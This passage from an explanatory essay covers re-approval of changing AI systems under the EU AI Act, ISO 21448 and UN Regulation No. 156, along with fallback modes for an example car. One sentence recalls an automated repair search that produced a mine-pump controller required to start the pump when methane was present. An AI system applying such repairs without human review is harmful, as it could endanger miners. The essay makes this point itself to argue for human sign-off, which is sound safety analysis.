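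The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a substantial modification as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The *Article 43* page exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The *Recital 128* page clarifies that the conformity assessment must also have covered them.

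For most listed uses, including recruitment and education, providers assess their own systems. Independent bodies assess some biometric systems, and products such as medical devices follow their own sector's procedures. The evidence must cover risk management, data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Even a thorough self-assessment leaves the company that wants a change to judge whether the change is substantial and, if so, whether the system still complies.

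These duties do not apply yet. Under the EU's 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

It is also unclear where a routine update ends and a substantial modification begins. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple, discusses several hard cases. In one, a personnel department lowers the cut-off score for its shortlist through a settings page provided by the vendor. This may change the system's risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Lowering the cut-off is legally analogous to relaxing a single number in an STL formula.

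In another case, a hospital uses several AI systems in sequence. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation, and another monitors patients afterwards, with tighter alarm limits for those whose estimated risk was high. The vendor of the risk model recalibrates it under an approved plan. The alarm system now receives different scores from those its makers tested it with, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Judged separately, neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the alarm system's assumption about the scores it receives is now false.

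Both the definition and the exception depend on what the provider foresaw, so the provider has a reason to describe future changes broadly. CERRE calls the scope of the initial assessment a strategic choice because it determines who will have to reassess the system later. A broad description saves time when conditions change, but if it covers almost any change, the exception amounts to advance approval of changes nobody has examined. CERRE asks the Commission for clearer criteria, with examples of changes that do and do not meet them. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026.

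Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A hospital that changes a system's purpose therefore cannot rely on the original vendor to take responsibility for the result. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes.

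### Road vehicles

The example car would fall largely outside these rules, because the EU regulates vehicles under separate laws and applies only a few articles of the AI Act to them directly. The most relevant technical standard is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as when low sun keeps a camera from detecting a pedestrian. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The aim is to make hazardous scenarios rare enough, including undiscovered ones.

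Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria and gathers evidence from analysis, simulation, track tests and road driving. It also has to monitor its vehicles after release and deal with hazards that emerge. Because ISO 21448 is a standard rather than an approval procedure, it doesn't list changes that are exempt from approval. The manufacturer has to reconsider whichever parts of the safety argument a change affects.

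An update may also need legal approval, depending on where the vehicle is sold and what the update changes. In the EU, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, an authority audits the manufacturer's process for managing software updates, and the manufacturer then examines each update. If an update affects characteristics covered by the vehicle's official approval, the authority has to extend that approval or grant a new one. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update and keep a record. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and no authority approves updates beforehand, although the regulator can demand a recall later.

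| Rules | What may change without new approval | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plans | Specific changes in an authorised plan | The FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer each change | Tests against criteria fixed in advance |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028) | Changes that are not substantial, including planned learning | Often the provider, sometimes an independent body | Documents showing that the system meets the Act's requirements |
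| ISO 21448 | The standard grants no approvals | The manufacturer | A safety argument, tests and monitoring after release |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | Updates that don't affect the vehicle's official approval | The manufacturer makes the first judgement, the authority approves the rest | An audited update process and records of each update |

The FDA's plans, the AI Act's definition and the UN regulation all concern changes to the product, but drift can make an approved system dangerous without changing the product. If wet leaves reduce braking to 6.3 m/s², nobody has modified the car, so the duty to seek a new approval doesn't arise. The company has to find the problem through other duties, such as the post-release monitoring that the AI Act and ISO 21448 both require, because waiting until the next planned update would be too late.

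### What the system does while people decide

Rain can make a road slippery within minutes, while a new approval may take months. Software can repair the specification immediately, as the adaptive shield does for the mine pump, but the same kind of search produced a controller that had to start the pump when methane was present. If a wrong repair could injure someone, people need to see the repair before it takes effect.

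Engineers can also prepare revisions in advance. They can verify a wet-road version that assumes only 4 m/s² of deceleration and brakes at 36 m, and have it approved with the original. The car switches to it when its monitor detects poor grip. The FDA's plans and the AI Act's treatment of foreseen changes both allow for this. Preparing revisions doesn't help with a change nobody predicted, such as a new road surface that confuses the detector.

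For those cases the system needs a fallback, a mode that relies on as few assumptions as possible. If the example car drives at 9 m/s (32 km/h), it can stop within 25 m even when the road allows only 2 m/s²:

0.5 × 9 + 81/4 = 24.75 m.

The car could slow to this speed whenever its monitor can no longer confirm that it has the grip it needs, and stay at that speed until people have approved a new specification. This would delay passengers rather than put pedestrians at risk, and nobody would need to approve a revision in a hurry.

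However, reaching the fallback takes time and distance. On a road that allows 2 m/s², slowing from 15 to 9 m/s takes 3 s and 36 m. For most of that stretch, the car could not avoid an obstacle that came into view 25 m ahead. The monitor therefore has to trigger the fallback before the assumption fails, for example when rain starts rather than when the wheels first slip.

Stopping or slowing down isn't always a safe fallback. A car that crawls along a motorway may be hit from behind, a ventilator has to keep running, and a mine pump that stays off lets the water rise. Designers have to verify the fallback like any other part of the specification. For some systems, the best available fallback is to alert a person who can take over. That person needs to be ready, which is another assumption to monitor.

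A fallback also puts pressure on the people who approve revisions. At 9 m/s instead of 15, each trip takes two thirds longer, and the company loses money every day it waits. Its managers may then accept weak evidence to get the cars back to full speed. A sensible compromise is to require full sign-off before anyone loosens a rule, but not before a stricter one takes effect, as long as the specification stays realisable. On the wet road, the cars could then slow down on a monitor's report but would need approval before speeding up again under a weaker guarantee.
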